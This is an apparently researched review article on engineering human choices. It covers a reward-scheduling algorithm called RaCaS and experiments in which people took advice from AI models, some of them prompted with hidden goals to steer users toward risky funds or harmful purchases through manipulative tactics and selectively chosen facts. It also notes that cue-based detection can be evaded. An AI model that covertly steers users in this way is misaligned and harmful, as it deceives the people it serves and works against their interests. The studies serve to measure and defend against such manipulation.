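Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem got the idea for their dynamic entry while testing static schedules on colleagues, who kept saying things like "I think I've figured out the logic." The two researchers suspected that people enjoyed feeling they understood the game, apart from any rewards. They wrote an algorithm called RaCaS, short for Regularity as Carrot and Stick, that gives players a pattern to find on the target and interrupts it when they try the other option.

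The pattern develops over six stages:

| Stage | Trials | The target pays on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–11 | every second click |
| 1 | 12–25 | every third click |
| 2 | 26–40 | every fourth click |
| 3 | 41–60 | every fifth click |
| 4 | 61–80 | every fourth click |
| 5 | 81–100 | every third click |

A player who stays with the target therefore sees the gaps between rewards slowly lengthen and then shorten again. Each gap length repeats long enough for the player to learn it, then changes by one click, which gives the player something new to work out. The longer gaps also make the target's 25 rewards last, since rewarding every second click would use them up by trial 50.

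RaCaS punishes the player for trying the other option by stopping the reward sequence, which starts again only once the player has gone back to the target and stayed with it. The player can no longer tell when the next reward will come, though there is no fine. To help players who are getting discouraged, RaCaS switches to a simpler pattern with easier rewards after ten clicks in a row without one.

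RaCaS must also place 25 rewards on the other option. It puts them on trials when the target is also due to give a reward, so a player who has learned the rhythm will choose the target and miss the reward on the other option. Any rewards left over go into the final trials. Placing rewards where the player will miss them is the same trick as the neural-network adversary's "burning", but RaCaS doesn't need a model to predict when the player will choose the target, because the rhythm gives the player a reason to choose it then.

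The organisers tested two nearly identical versions of RaCaS on a total of 262 people. Players chose the target 70.4% of the time with one version and 69.2% with the other, which was not a significant difference. The average was 69.8%, so players chose the target more than twice as often as the other option. Both versions beat every other entry in either track. The average shift away from 50% was 1.16 times the standard deviation between players (Cohen's *d* = 1.16). The standard deviation was therefore about 17 percentage points, which means that players varied widely, with some choosing the target almost every time and others splitting their choices almost evenly.

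### What it cost the players

People under RaCaS found about 25.4 rewards on average, not significantly more than the 25 they could expect from tossing a coin on every trial. They were trying to earn as much as possible, and what they saw suggested that the target gave more rewards. But a player who always chooses the target can find at most 25 rewards. Finding more requires collecting from both options, which RaCaS discourages.

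The least biased players, who chose the target on 40 to 60% of trials, found more rewards than the rest. Under RaCaS they averaged 28, compared with 24.6 for everyone else. Under the other entries the averages were 30.6 and 28.6, so even the more biased players there did better on average than the least biased players under RaCaS.

Some of this advantage probably came at the end of the game, when the other option often had many rewards left. A player who was still willing to look around could find them and switch, ending up both richer and less biased. The correlation therefore doesn't prove that being more open-minded from the first trial would have paid equally well. The two RaCaS groups' earnings differed by about three cents, and everyone also received 40 cents for taking part.

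### Why did it work?

The title of the RaCaS paper attributes the result to people's attraction to patterns, but Shani-Narkiss and colleagues are cautious about the cause. Players may have liked being able to predict the next reward, or they may have liked feeling in control of it. A correct prediction might act as a reward and strengthen the choice that led to it. Or the pattern may have made the target feel less risky than an option whose payoffs seemed haphazard. The experiment cannot show which of these explanations is right, because the researchers did not vary them separately or ask players what they felt.

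RaCaS may also have worked for a simpler reason. It rewards the target generously in the opening trials, gives nothing for the other option, and then hides the other option's rewards. This would favour the target even if nobody noticed a pattern. The team's static schedule, which used early rewards and hiding but not the evolving rhythm, reached about 64%. By that comparison, the rhythm, the penalty for leaving and the ability to react to each player together added around six points, and the pattern alone may have added less. Inertia may have helped too, since the first stage gets players to click on the target repeatedly.

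Independent evidence supports the idea that people look for patterns in games like this. Feher da Silva and colleagues had 84 young adults predict which of two outcomes would come next in a random sequence where one came up 70% of the time. The best strategy was to predict the more common outcome every time. The researchers fitted a model to the choices and estimated that 85% of participants were searching for a pattern that did not exist, typically one in which each outcome depended on the one or two before it. But this search reduced performance by only about 6%, compared with 19% for exploration and 13% for giving too much weight to recent outcomes. So pattern-seeking seems to be common, but that doesn't mean it strongly drives choices.

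A direct test would compare RaCaS with a version that reacts to the player and hides rewards in the same way but delivers them at irregular intervals. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues suggest similar experiments, using algorithms that differ in how regular their rewards are and asking players how much control they felt and whether they could reproduce the pattern. Until someone does this, RaCaS is better evidence that a tactic works than that it exploits a particular weakness. That limits its use in a map of vulnerabilities, because advice to be wary of regular rewards would do little good if the bias came mostly from the hidden rewards.

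### Models or intuition?

The two papers reporting the results appeared in the same journal in 2025, but their conclusions differ. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein conclude that choice engineering was the most successful way to shape behaviour in their task, and that quantitative models are ready for this use. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that a qualitative idea beat all its competitors, and that models based only on learning from reward may be incomplete.

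Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between the static and dynamic tracks. The first paper is about static schedules, where the designer never sees the player's choices. Every reward has to suit a population whose histories differ more and more as the game goes on, and the designer cannot correct a mistake on trial 20 at trial 21. A good model is especially valuable because it lets the designer work through the consequences in advance. In the dynamic track, the program sees every choice, and with that constant feedback even a rough idea can work well. RaCaS, for example, doesn't need to predict when a player will stray, because it can wait until that happens and then stop the pattern.

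The gap between 69.8% and about 65% is also not a fair comparison of intuition with models, because RaCaS could react to its players, unlike the CATIE schedule. In Dan and Loewenstein's earlier simulations, switching from a static to a dynamic schedule with the same model of the player raised the bias from 64% to 70%.

The tracks don't explain everything, though, because engineers could also enter the dynamic track, where an accurate model should help too. RaCaS beat the entries that teams submitted, but not necessarily the best that a model could do. The obvious missing opponent is a dynamic program optimised for CATIE. Dan and Loewenstein had trained one by 2019, but published only its poor result against simulated Q-learners. That result is weak evidence of how the program would do with people, since the static CATIE schedule also did badly in simulation and then won with people.

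The two camps also overlap. CATIE is a quantitative model built from psychological ideas about habit, surprise and the search for patterns. RaCaS began as a hunch, but its designers had to turn it into exact intervals and conditions, which they adjusted after trying it on themselves and their colleagues. Both assume that people look for patterns in the order of rewards, which simple Q-learning leaves out. The RaCaS paper's criticism of reward-learning models therefore applies much more to Q-learning than to CATIE.

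Other researchers have reached similar doubts without trying to steer anyone's choices. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) question the common assumption that a few gradually updated numbers can both summarise a person's past rewards and drive the next choice. They combine neural networks with conventional cognitive models, which might eventually reduce the need to choose between a readable equation and a flexible network.

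Both papers also have winners among their authors. Plonsky helped design CATIE and co-wrote the static paper. The people who wrote RaCaS also wrote the RaCaS paper, with a psychologist whose theory of motivation it supports. This is not improper, because the organisers had offered co-authorship to winning teams from the start. But each interpretation comes from people with a stake in it, so the bias figures are more reliable than the explanations for them.

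The 2020 adversary's 70% is almost the same as the RaCaS figure, but nobody has tested the two in the same experiment. Their separate experiments recruited different people at different times and had no shared control group. If the adversary's players varied as much as those under RaCaS, both groups were too small to reliably detect a difference of less than three or four percentage points.

There is also little reason to think that 70% is a ceiling. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues admit that several of their design decisions were arbitrary and regard their result as a lower bound. The adversary and RaCaS use much the same tactics, so they may have found the same weakness in different ways. If so, combining them would add little. But if the adversary works without a regular rhythm, adding one could increase the bias.

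## Experiments in which people consult an AI before deciding

The adversaries in the three games had few moves. The bandit adversary could place rewards in four ways, and the trustee could choose among five repayments. An AI that gives advice in words can make an argument, flatter the user, invent a deadline or leave out an inconvenient fact. The user also has more ways to resist, such as asking for evidence, pointing out a contradiction or discounting the advice because of its source.

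Language also makes the influence harder to measure. A conversation about investments has no built-in baseline like the 50% in the bandit task, so researchers need a comparison group to show what people would have done otherwise. The results depend a good deal on which comparison group they choose.

### Conversations and flip cards

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest of these studies, with 10,101 people and the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, whose model card reports some of the results. The nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants first placed their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the American finance experiment, for example, they split an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a riskier one. About a third of participants then read flip cards, while the others exchanged at least five rounds of messages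 with the AI. Everyone then gave their view again.

The flip cards used as the control condition also push people in one direction. The group steered towards the risky fund saw three arguments for it and three against the stable one. The experiment therefore measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. It can't show how far either group would have moved after seeing balanced information.

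The researchers gave the AI one of two prompts, both of which included a covert goal, such as getting the person to favour the risky fund. With explicit steering, they also instructed it to use particular manipulative tactics. With non-explicit steering, they left out that instruction and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

The researchers counted two kinds of change in belief. A view "flipped" if it crossed the midpoint to the side the AI or the cards favored, even if it moved only from 49 to 51. A view "strengthened" if the person was neutral or already leaned the intended way and then moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80.

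Participants could then act on their views, with small sums at stake. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3. In the finance experiments, they could ask to see a professional adviser and stake an extra $1 or so on the portfolio they had chosen, which could double or halve. In the health experiments, they could ask for a consultation and spend some of their bonus on a few days' supply of a food supplement. The researchers told participants at the end that the charities, funds and supplements did not exist.

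These percentages follow from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published:

| Outcome | AI with explicit steering | AI with non-explicit steering | Flip cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: view strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: view flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
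| Finance: view strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: view flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: view strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Conversation had its clearest effect in finance. In policy, talking to the AI also changed more minds than reading the cards did, and led more people to sign, but the small difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, people were less likely to strengthen their view after talking to the AI under non-explicit steering than after reading the cards.

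Akbulut and colleagues describe the AI as least effective in health, but much of this result comes from how well the health cards performed. With explicit steering, the AI strengthened the views of 59% of people in health and only 49% in finance. The health cards, which the researchers wrote as reviews from a focus group, strengthened the views of 58%, compared with 17% for the finance cards. The researchers acknowledge that this could explain part of the difference. People also rated the health AI as more repetitive and less knowledgeable, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to the prompt.

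The behavioural tests should also be interpreted with care. The finance test counts everyone who staked the bonus on their final portfolio, whichever fund they favoured, so it could include someone who ignored the AI's advice but grew more confident by talking the matter through. The test shows that people were more willing to act after a conversation, but not that the AI got them to act against their interests.

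Results also varied by country, with participants in India differing significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and policy, for instance, participants in India were more willing to commit money even though fewer of them strengthened their views.

Despite these problems, this is the strongest of the conversational studies. It has a large sample, random assignment and some choices with money attached.

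### Tactics, hidden goals and facts

Akbulut and colleagues also measured how often the AI used manipulative tactics. They used a second language model to check the AI's replies in the policy experiments for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, blaming or disparaging another group, casting doubt on other sources, casting doubt on the user's perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. The model detected at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

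The AI used manipulative cues in more than three times as many replies when prompted to do so, but the four policy outcomes were almost the same under both prompts, with no significant differences. This illustrates the difference between propensity, or how often an AI uses such tactics, and efficacy, or how much people change. A developer who counted only the cues would have judged the version prompted to use them far more dangerous, although both versions had about the same effect on people.

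The researchers counted cues only in policy, so they showed the gap directly only there. In health, the AI with explicit steering flipped 55% of views, significantly more than the 41% flipped by the AI with non-explicit steering. Tactics may therefore matter more in some settings than in others.

The cue rates are also approximate. The judging model was 95% accurate on examples that experts considered clear, but only 57% accurate against human labels on a set of difficult cases. Those human labels matched expert opinion no better than chance. The large difference between 30.3% and 8.8% is more reliable than either figure alone.

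The corrected version of the paper, which fixes a data-filtering error, reports that people were less likely to change their views in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to do so where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources. These correlations are weak evidence about what works. The researchers did not adjust for the number of correlations they examined, and the cause could run the other way, since an AI might appeal to guilt because the user is resisting.

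A smaller experiment also found no benefit from adding tactics. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial in which 233 people played an imaginary user and got advice from an assistant built on GPT-4o. Each person worked through three scenarios, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as criticism at work. Every scenario offered four options, one designed to be best and three to be harmful. In the shopping scenarios, the harmful options were a product that probably did not exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low price but costly subscription fees. Participants rated all four options, talked to the AI for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

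One version of the AI had instructions to help the user, a second had a hidden goal of promoting one of the harmful options, and a third had the same kind of goal plus a list of psychological tactics. All three groups talked to the same underlying model, so this trial isolates the effect of a hidden goal better than a comparison with flip cards does.

In the shopping scenarios, people shifted to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the second version and 59.6% with the third. The rate with the helpful version was either 28.3% or 35.8%; the results section and the abstract give different figures. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3% and 41.5% for the two manipulative versions and 12.8% for the helpful one. Moving from one harmful option to another also counted, so not all of these people had started with the best choice.

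Sabour and colleagues treated each person's three scenarios as separate observations, which makes their statistics look more certain than they are. Each group had only about 40 people, but the shopping difference is large enough that it would probably remain if each person were counted once, whichever figure for the helpful version is correct. A more serious limit is that the purchases were imaginary, so nobody stood to lose anything by following bad advice.

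Giving GPT-4o the list of tactics barely raised the rate of harmful shifts. But the version without the list had the participant's results from a short personality test, and it was prompted to reason about the participant's beliefs and emotions, consider weaknesses associated with their personality, and then choose a strategy. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-4o did not need a list of tactics, but the tactics it chose for itself may still have mattered.

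The list may have made the influence easier to spot. When the researchers asked for general impressions of the shopping assistant, 29% of people who had used the version with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those who had used the version without it. Most people in both groups still called the assistant helpful. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10% mentioned a possible motive. The researchers had not asked about motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious than said so.

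Sabour and colleagues also looked for traits that made people easier to influence. Lower self-esteem was associated with more harmful shifts in the shopping scenarios, but the result was only just statistically significant and they tested many traits. The link is worth testing in a larger study, but it is not a reliable way to identify vulnerable people.

If extra tactics add little, ordinary arguments may account for much of the AI's influence. More than 90% of the AI's policy replies under non-explicit steering contained none of the eight cues, yet the AI still outperformed the flip cards. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments on political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in which the density of facts in an AI's replies mattered more than whether the replies were tailored to the individual. Changing someone's mind with relevant facts would normally count as rational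 persuasion, but an AI with a hidden goal can choose which facts to present, and the user may not know about the goal.

*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger link between manipulative wording and its effects. The researchers gave 120 people twelve tasks with neutral or manipulative AI responses. They scored vulnerability from 0 to 1 with an index that combines compliance, trust and emotional reaction. Average vulnerability was 0.58 for appeals to authority, 0.53 for emotional urgency and 0.22 for neutral wording. They also report that some of the effect lasted a week.

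This is weak evidence. The main statistical test implies an effect size of about 0.19, but the paper gives 0.41. It also gives the correlation between manipulative intensity and vulnerability as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. The scores rise by 0.16 or 0.17 at every step in intensity for all four kinds of manipulation, which is surprisingly regular for data from 120 people. The researchers do not report plain compliance rates, so readers cannot use them to check the index. Until they publish their data, the study gives little reason to doubt the gap that Akbulut and colleagues found.

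### Belief in an AI's prediction

An AI can also influence a choice without recommending anything. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tests what happens when people believe that an AI has already predicted what they will do. It reports four preregistered studies with 1,305 people in total.

The main game is a version of Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment from decision theory. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that the player would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. The AI makes its prediction before the player chooses, and the player doesn't know what it is.

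| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays $1 more in either column. But a player who thinks the AI can foresee their choice may expect the prediction to match whatever they do. They would then compare $3 for taking only Box B with $1 for taking both, and choose only Box B, giving up the guaranteed dollar.

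In the first study, 41% of people took only Box B when the researchers said that an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel filled the box. The difference was larger in the second study, which had 601 people. There, 45% took only Box B with the AI, compared with 15.3% with a random generator. Among people who first chatted with the AI for eight rounds about their decision-making, 42% took only Box B. The AI had not made any predictions, so people were responding to the claim that it had, and the conversation did not make that claim more effective.

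Philosophers disagree about whether giving up the dollar is a mistake when the predictor is reliable. If *p* is the chance that the prediction matches the player's choice, taking only Box B pays 3*p* dollars on average and taking both boxes pays 1 + 3(1 − *p*). Taking only Box B therefore pays more only when *p* is above two thirds. In the second study, people facing the AI estimated its accuracy at about 62 or 63% on average, so even this calculation would not have justified giving up the dollar for a typical player.

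People who took one box and people who took two also gave similar estimates of the AI's accuracy. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differ in whether they treat their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. Some players, however, seem to have been confused. They said they expected the AI to predict a cautious choice, so they took only Box B to do the opposite. This strategy can't pay, because a prediction of "both boxes" leaves Box B empty.

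Naito and Shirado estimate that the players earned between 10.7% and 42.9% less than people who always take both boxes, depending on what the AI predicts. In the random groups, about 18% also gave up the dollar, so the belief in AI prediction accounts for roughly 25 of the 43 percentage points.

Predictions from human experts can also produce the effect. In the third study, 303 people read short stories with a similar structure. In one, they had to decide whether to turn down a job interview because another employer had predicted whether they would attend. Participants gave up the guaranteed benefit in 26.7% of cases when an AI made the prediction and 36.6% when human experts did, compared with 10.6% when nobody did. The underlying weakness seems to be a readiness to act on supposed foresight, whether it comes from an AI or another source.

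These experiments are well designed, with real payments in the main game and a control that changes only the source of the prediction. But no one in them had a hidden goal. They show a pattern that a manipulator could exploit by making false claims about an AI's powers, though they do not show anyone doing so.

### Agreement among advisers

Someone who distrusts one AI can consult several. In Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), *More Isn't Always Better*, 348 people in Japan each made 50 yes-or-no predictions about a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. They answered each question, saw advice from the AI, and could then change their answer. Because the questions have right answers, the experiment has as clear a benchmark as the simplest games.

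The advisers were small statistical models, each correct on exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. People were correct about 64% of the time before seeing any advice. In the income task, final accuracy was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three, but five advisers gave no significant improvement over one. Three advisers also helped in the dating task, but the number of advisers made no clear difference to predictions about reoffending.

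Agreement among the advisers had a much larger effect on whether people gave up their own answers. In the income task, participants switched 84% of the time on average when all three advisers disagreed with them, and 44% of the time when the advisers split two to one against them. Even participants who had been right kept their answer only 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, compared with 60% when two were wrong. The other tasks showed similar drops in how often people kept correct answers.

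Advisers who agree are more likely to be correct, so following a unanimous panel is often sensible. But these advisers had all learned from the same 500 cases and could easily share a mistake. So could several chatbots built on one model, or several accounts run by one company. A single dissenting adviser made people trust their own judgement much more.

Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign agreement at random. It depended on whether the statistical models happened to give the same answer, which they probably did more often in some kinds of case than in others. Each combination of task and panel size also had only about 30 people. The results are good evidence that people respond strongly to agreement, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain. In a further experiment with 88 people, presenting the advisers in a more human way did not increase conformity on average.

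In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) looked at moral questions, which have no agreed right answer. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some participants joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same unusual answers. Others heard an AI give such answers, with or without a sentence or two of philosophical reasoning. The AI was really recordings in a robotic voice that a researcher played. A control group answered with no outside influence.

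The researchers report that the AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the group of actors did, while the AI that gave no reasons had less effect. They measured conformity as the distance between a participant's answers and a set of "predicted" answers, with a smaller distance meaning more conformity. But they also say that the predicted answers came from the control group. If so, a smaller distance would mean that a participant had answered as people normally do and had resisted the influence. The interviews support the researchers' reading, since people who heard the AI that gave no reasons were often dismissive of it, but the paper does not resolve the contradiction.

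Comparing what people said aloud with what they wrote privately gives a clearer result. With the actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% with the AI when it gave reasons and 0.8% when it did not. People seem to have felt pressure to agree with other people in public, but little need to pretend to agree with a machine.

Venerina and colleagues argue that the AI's reasons changed what people really believed, perhaps lastingly. But they did not measure anyone's views beforehand or check them again later. They also had no group in which the actors gave reasons, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of an AI from the effect of hearing an argument. Each group had about 40 people, so the lack of a significant difference between the AI and the actors is weak evidence that the two are equally influential.

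### Comparison with the games

The human weaknesses found in these studies mostly concern how people treat a source. People followed an assistant that seemed helpful, gave up correct answers when several advisers agreed, and acted on predictions that nobody had made. In the bandit task, the adversary influences players through the results of their own choices, so they have no source to trust or distrust.

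The closest link between the bandit game and AI advice is probably selective evidence. When the bandit adversary "burns" the other square's rewards, the player sees genuine results that give a false impression. An adviser with a hidden goal can also mislead by presenting accurate facts that all favour one option. In both cases, a person can reason sensibly from what they see and still go wrong because the adversary or adviser chose what to show them.

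Both kinds of experiment also show that steering people does not require an elaborate method. In the bandit task, a hand-written rule did as well as a neural network. In the conversations, an AI given only a goal was often as effective as one also given a set of tactics. This is a problem for defences that rely on recognising particular tactics, because an AI could avoid the obvious ones and lose little of its influence.

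The results differ more on whether experience helps. In their fourth study, Naito and Shirado had 201 people play the box game for five rounds and showed them the AI's prediction after each one. When the AI always predicted "both boxes", anyone who took only Box B got nothing, and the share who took only Box B fell to 30.6% by the last round, still twice the rate in the earlier random groups. When the AI always predicted "only Box B", the share hardly changed. People who took only Box B received $3 each time and kept missing the extra dollar from taking both, although they had enough information to notice it.

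This suggests that people learn from an obvious loss more readily than from a missed gain. It may help explain why players in the bandit task stay with the target, since they never see the rewards they miss.

Sabour and colleagues criticise game-based research for reducing behaviour to predictable patterns and leaving out emotional weaknesses. That is a fair description of the bandit task, though their own participants also chose from four prepared options, on behalf of a fictional person. Conversations are closer to the situations people worry about with AI, but they reveal less about causes. Experimenters can show that a hidden goal or a claim of prediction changed people's choices, but they usually can't tell which sentence did it. In a game, they can change the timing of a single reward and measure what happens next.

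None of these studies had the same people both play a reward game and consult an AI. A player who is easy to steer with well-timed rewards may or may not be easy to persuade in conversation, so the two kinds of vulnerability should be mapped separately for now.

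## How far the findings carry over to real decisions

A weakness found in a game is useful evidence about everyday manipulation only if several conditions hold. A tactic developed on a model of people must also work on real people, and its effect must last beyond the game session. It must also work on shoppers and app users, who have other information and other things to do. Finally, someone must be using a similar tactic in a real product. Any losses in effect size multiply across steps, so an effect that keeps half its size at each of three steps ends up at an eighth. Nobody seems to have followed a single tactic through all these steps, and the evidence for each step comes from different studies of different tactics.

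### From a model of people to people

In the bandit task, the adversary's bias fell from 76.4% against the learner model to 70% with people. Some loss is likely even when a model makes no systematic mistakes, because of the winner's curse. Suppose a designer has ten tactics that would each shift people's choices by 15 percentage points, and a model whose predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the designer picks the tactic with the largest predicted effect, it will be the one whose effect the model overestimates most. Its predicted effect will be about 23 points on average, but people will still move by only 15. An adversary searches far more than ten possibilities, many of them outside the training data, where the model's errors are probably larger.

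A model trained on many kinds of experiment might make fewer such errors. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on text versions of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people.

Binz and colleagues scored Centaur with the same kind of penalty used to train a learner model. For people who were not in the training data, the average penalty per response was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.56 for existing cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur therefore typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with about 57% for the cognitive models.

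Centaur also predicted choices well after some changes to the task. In a bandit game with three options, which its training data did not include, its penalty was 0.42. A cognitive model fitted to a similar two-option game had a penalty of 0.98, little better than the 1.10 from guessing at random.

Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to try out experiments before running them on people, for instance to find the designs with the largest effects. Researchers could search for human weaknesses in the same way and test only the most promising ones on volunteers. But Centaur would then have to stand in for a participant, which is harder than predicting what a real participant will do.

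*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between predicting a person's choices and playing the game with an example in which one option pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap halfway through. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on most trials, because people mostly repeat themselves. When the person switches, the model is given the new choice and predicts that the person will repeat it. If the model has to play the game itself, it is given only its own past choices and may never switch.

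Centaur had a milder version of this problem. It predicted choices in the game better than Llama did, but when it played alone, it adapted only weakly after the swap. In some runs it chose the same option throughout, and in others it seemed to choose almost at random. However, the comparison data for this game came from a reward-learning formula, so the test shows that Centaur differs from a standard model of people, which is only indirect evidence that it differs from people themselves.

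In a second game, Namazova and colleagues used human data. People explore more when they have six free choices left than when they have one, but Centaur did not reproduce this pattern. Binz and colleagues had reported success on the same game, with an average score of 54.1 for Centaur and 52.8 for people. Both findings can be right, because a player can earn a human-like score without exploring when people do.

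This matters a lot for steering, because an adversary trains against a model that plays on its own. If the model sometimes gets stuck on one option after a few rewards, the adversary will probably learn to give most of its rewards early, and real players will then switch to other options.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate. They deleted the instructions from four of the tasks that Centaur predicts best, leaving only the record of each trial. Centaur still beat the specialist cognitive models on all four, and did so again when they replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. However, it predicted better with the original instructions.

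The order to answer "J" may be a weaker test than it looks. Centaur is built to predict what a person did, and a record full of other answers is good evidence that the person wasn't following the order. An adversary could also exploit patterns of repeating and alternating without knowing why people have them. The more serious worry is that Centaur may fail to predict how people would react to the same choice described in new words.

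Other critics object to Centaur as a theory of the mind. Pirolli (2025) argues in *Not Even Wrong* that it models behaviour without cognition. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports tests in which its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Neither objection rules out using Centaur to look for tactics for influencing people, since steering people requires only accurate predictions of their behaviour.

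Some evidence also supports using simulated participants. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed experiments, ran them on 25 copies of Centaur at a time and developed theories from the results. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with people and concluded that such theories can generalise to humans. However, the people in those experiments were not facing an adversary.

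Ordinary chatbots seem to be less reliable stand-ins for people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that language models produced significant results for up to 83% of effects that were not significant in people, depending on the model. A map of weaknesses based on such simulations could include many false positives. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) found that all the models it tested differed significantly from people in how they responded to nudges chosen to be optimal, though those models are now old.

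Chatbots also differ from people in what persuades them. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models and people agreed on which arguments were persuasive only slightly more than expected by chance (Cohen's κ between 0.08 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). The models gave less weight to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility than people did. A developer who tested a manipulative assistant only on simulated users could miss the appeals that work best on real users.

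Giving simulated people more structure may make them more realistic. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulated person with an explicit record of beliefs that each message updates. This simulated person scored 81 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for a human reference and 64 for prompted language models. Simulated people already make it easy to generate candidate weaknesses, but only tests on real people can confirm them.

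### From minutes to months

The three games measure choices within a single session. The most relevant study of what happens afterwards is *Stability and robustness of idiosyncratic choice bias* (Lebovich, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025). Yonatan Loewenstein, who co-organised the Choice Engineering Competition, helped to run it. The study followed 319 people in two experiments and compared preferences created by feedback with the small personal leanings that people show even when two options are equivalent and they get no feedback.

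*Rooted in Choice*, a first-person account of the research, describes two experiments. In one, people did the same perceptual task twice without feedback, either 8 or 22 months apart, and their personal leanings were strongly correlated across the two sessions. In the other, a middle session included feedback designed to push people towards one option. The push still affected their choices a day later, but the effect had halved after a month. Their original leanings also came back, in that their choices resembled those from before the feedback more closely after a month than after a day.

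The researchers estimate by extrapolation that only 1% of the effect would remain after five months. If the effect halved every month, as the one-month result implies, about 3% would remain, so their estimate assumes slightly faster fading.

Nobody has reported retesting bandit players a month later to see whether they still favour the target. The Lebovich study used a different task and different feedback, but the bandit adversary also works through feedback in one short session, so it is reasonable to expect its effect to fade too.

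A company that sees its users every week can build up a large effect even if the effect of each session fades. Suppose each session adds the same effect and half of it fades within a month. Monthly sessions would build up to twice the effect of one session, and weekly sessions to between six and seven times. Real effects would level off well before that if the first session was already strong, because nobody can choose an option more than 100% of the time. The fading reported by Lebovich and colleagues is therefore much more reassuring about a single encounter than about a product people use daily.

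Persuasion by argument may also last longer than a preference created by rewards. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found that a short conversation with GPT-4 weakened people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the change was still there two months later. The AI was giving evidence against false beliefs, so this wasn't manipulation, but the result means we can't assume that the effects of a conversation fade as the effects of feedback do.

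### From the laboratory to the field

Nudges provide the largest body of evidence on how behavioural techniques work outside the laboratory. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared trials published in academic journals with 126 trials run by two American "nudge units", teams that test such techniques for government agencies. The nudge-unit trials covered about 23 million people and included failures as well as successes. Nudges raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 points in the nudge-unit trials.

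The academic trials were also done largely in the field, so the difference between laboratory and real life can't fully explain the gap. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of it to selective publication, made worse by small samples. A small trial reaches statistical significance only if its estimate is large, so if journals mostly publish significant results, the published average will be too high. The same problem could affect research on AI manipulation, where many experiments have only about 40 people per group.

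Another dispute concerned *The effectiveness of nudging*, a meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues (2022) that combined more than 200 studies and reported an average effect of *d* = 0.43. When Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with a correction for publication bias, the average fell to *d* = 0.04 (95% credible interval 0.00 to 0.14), as Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report.

In the exchange that followed, Szaszi and colleagues (2022) argued in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* that nudges vary too much for one average effect to be informative, and that researchers should work out when each kind works. Mertens and colleagues also emphasised this variation in their reply. The point is fair, since nudges range from a reworded letter to a changed default. But it doesn't show that the original estimate was right, and a claim that a particular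 nudge is powerful still needs good evidence for that nudge.

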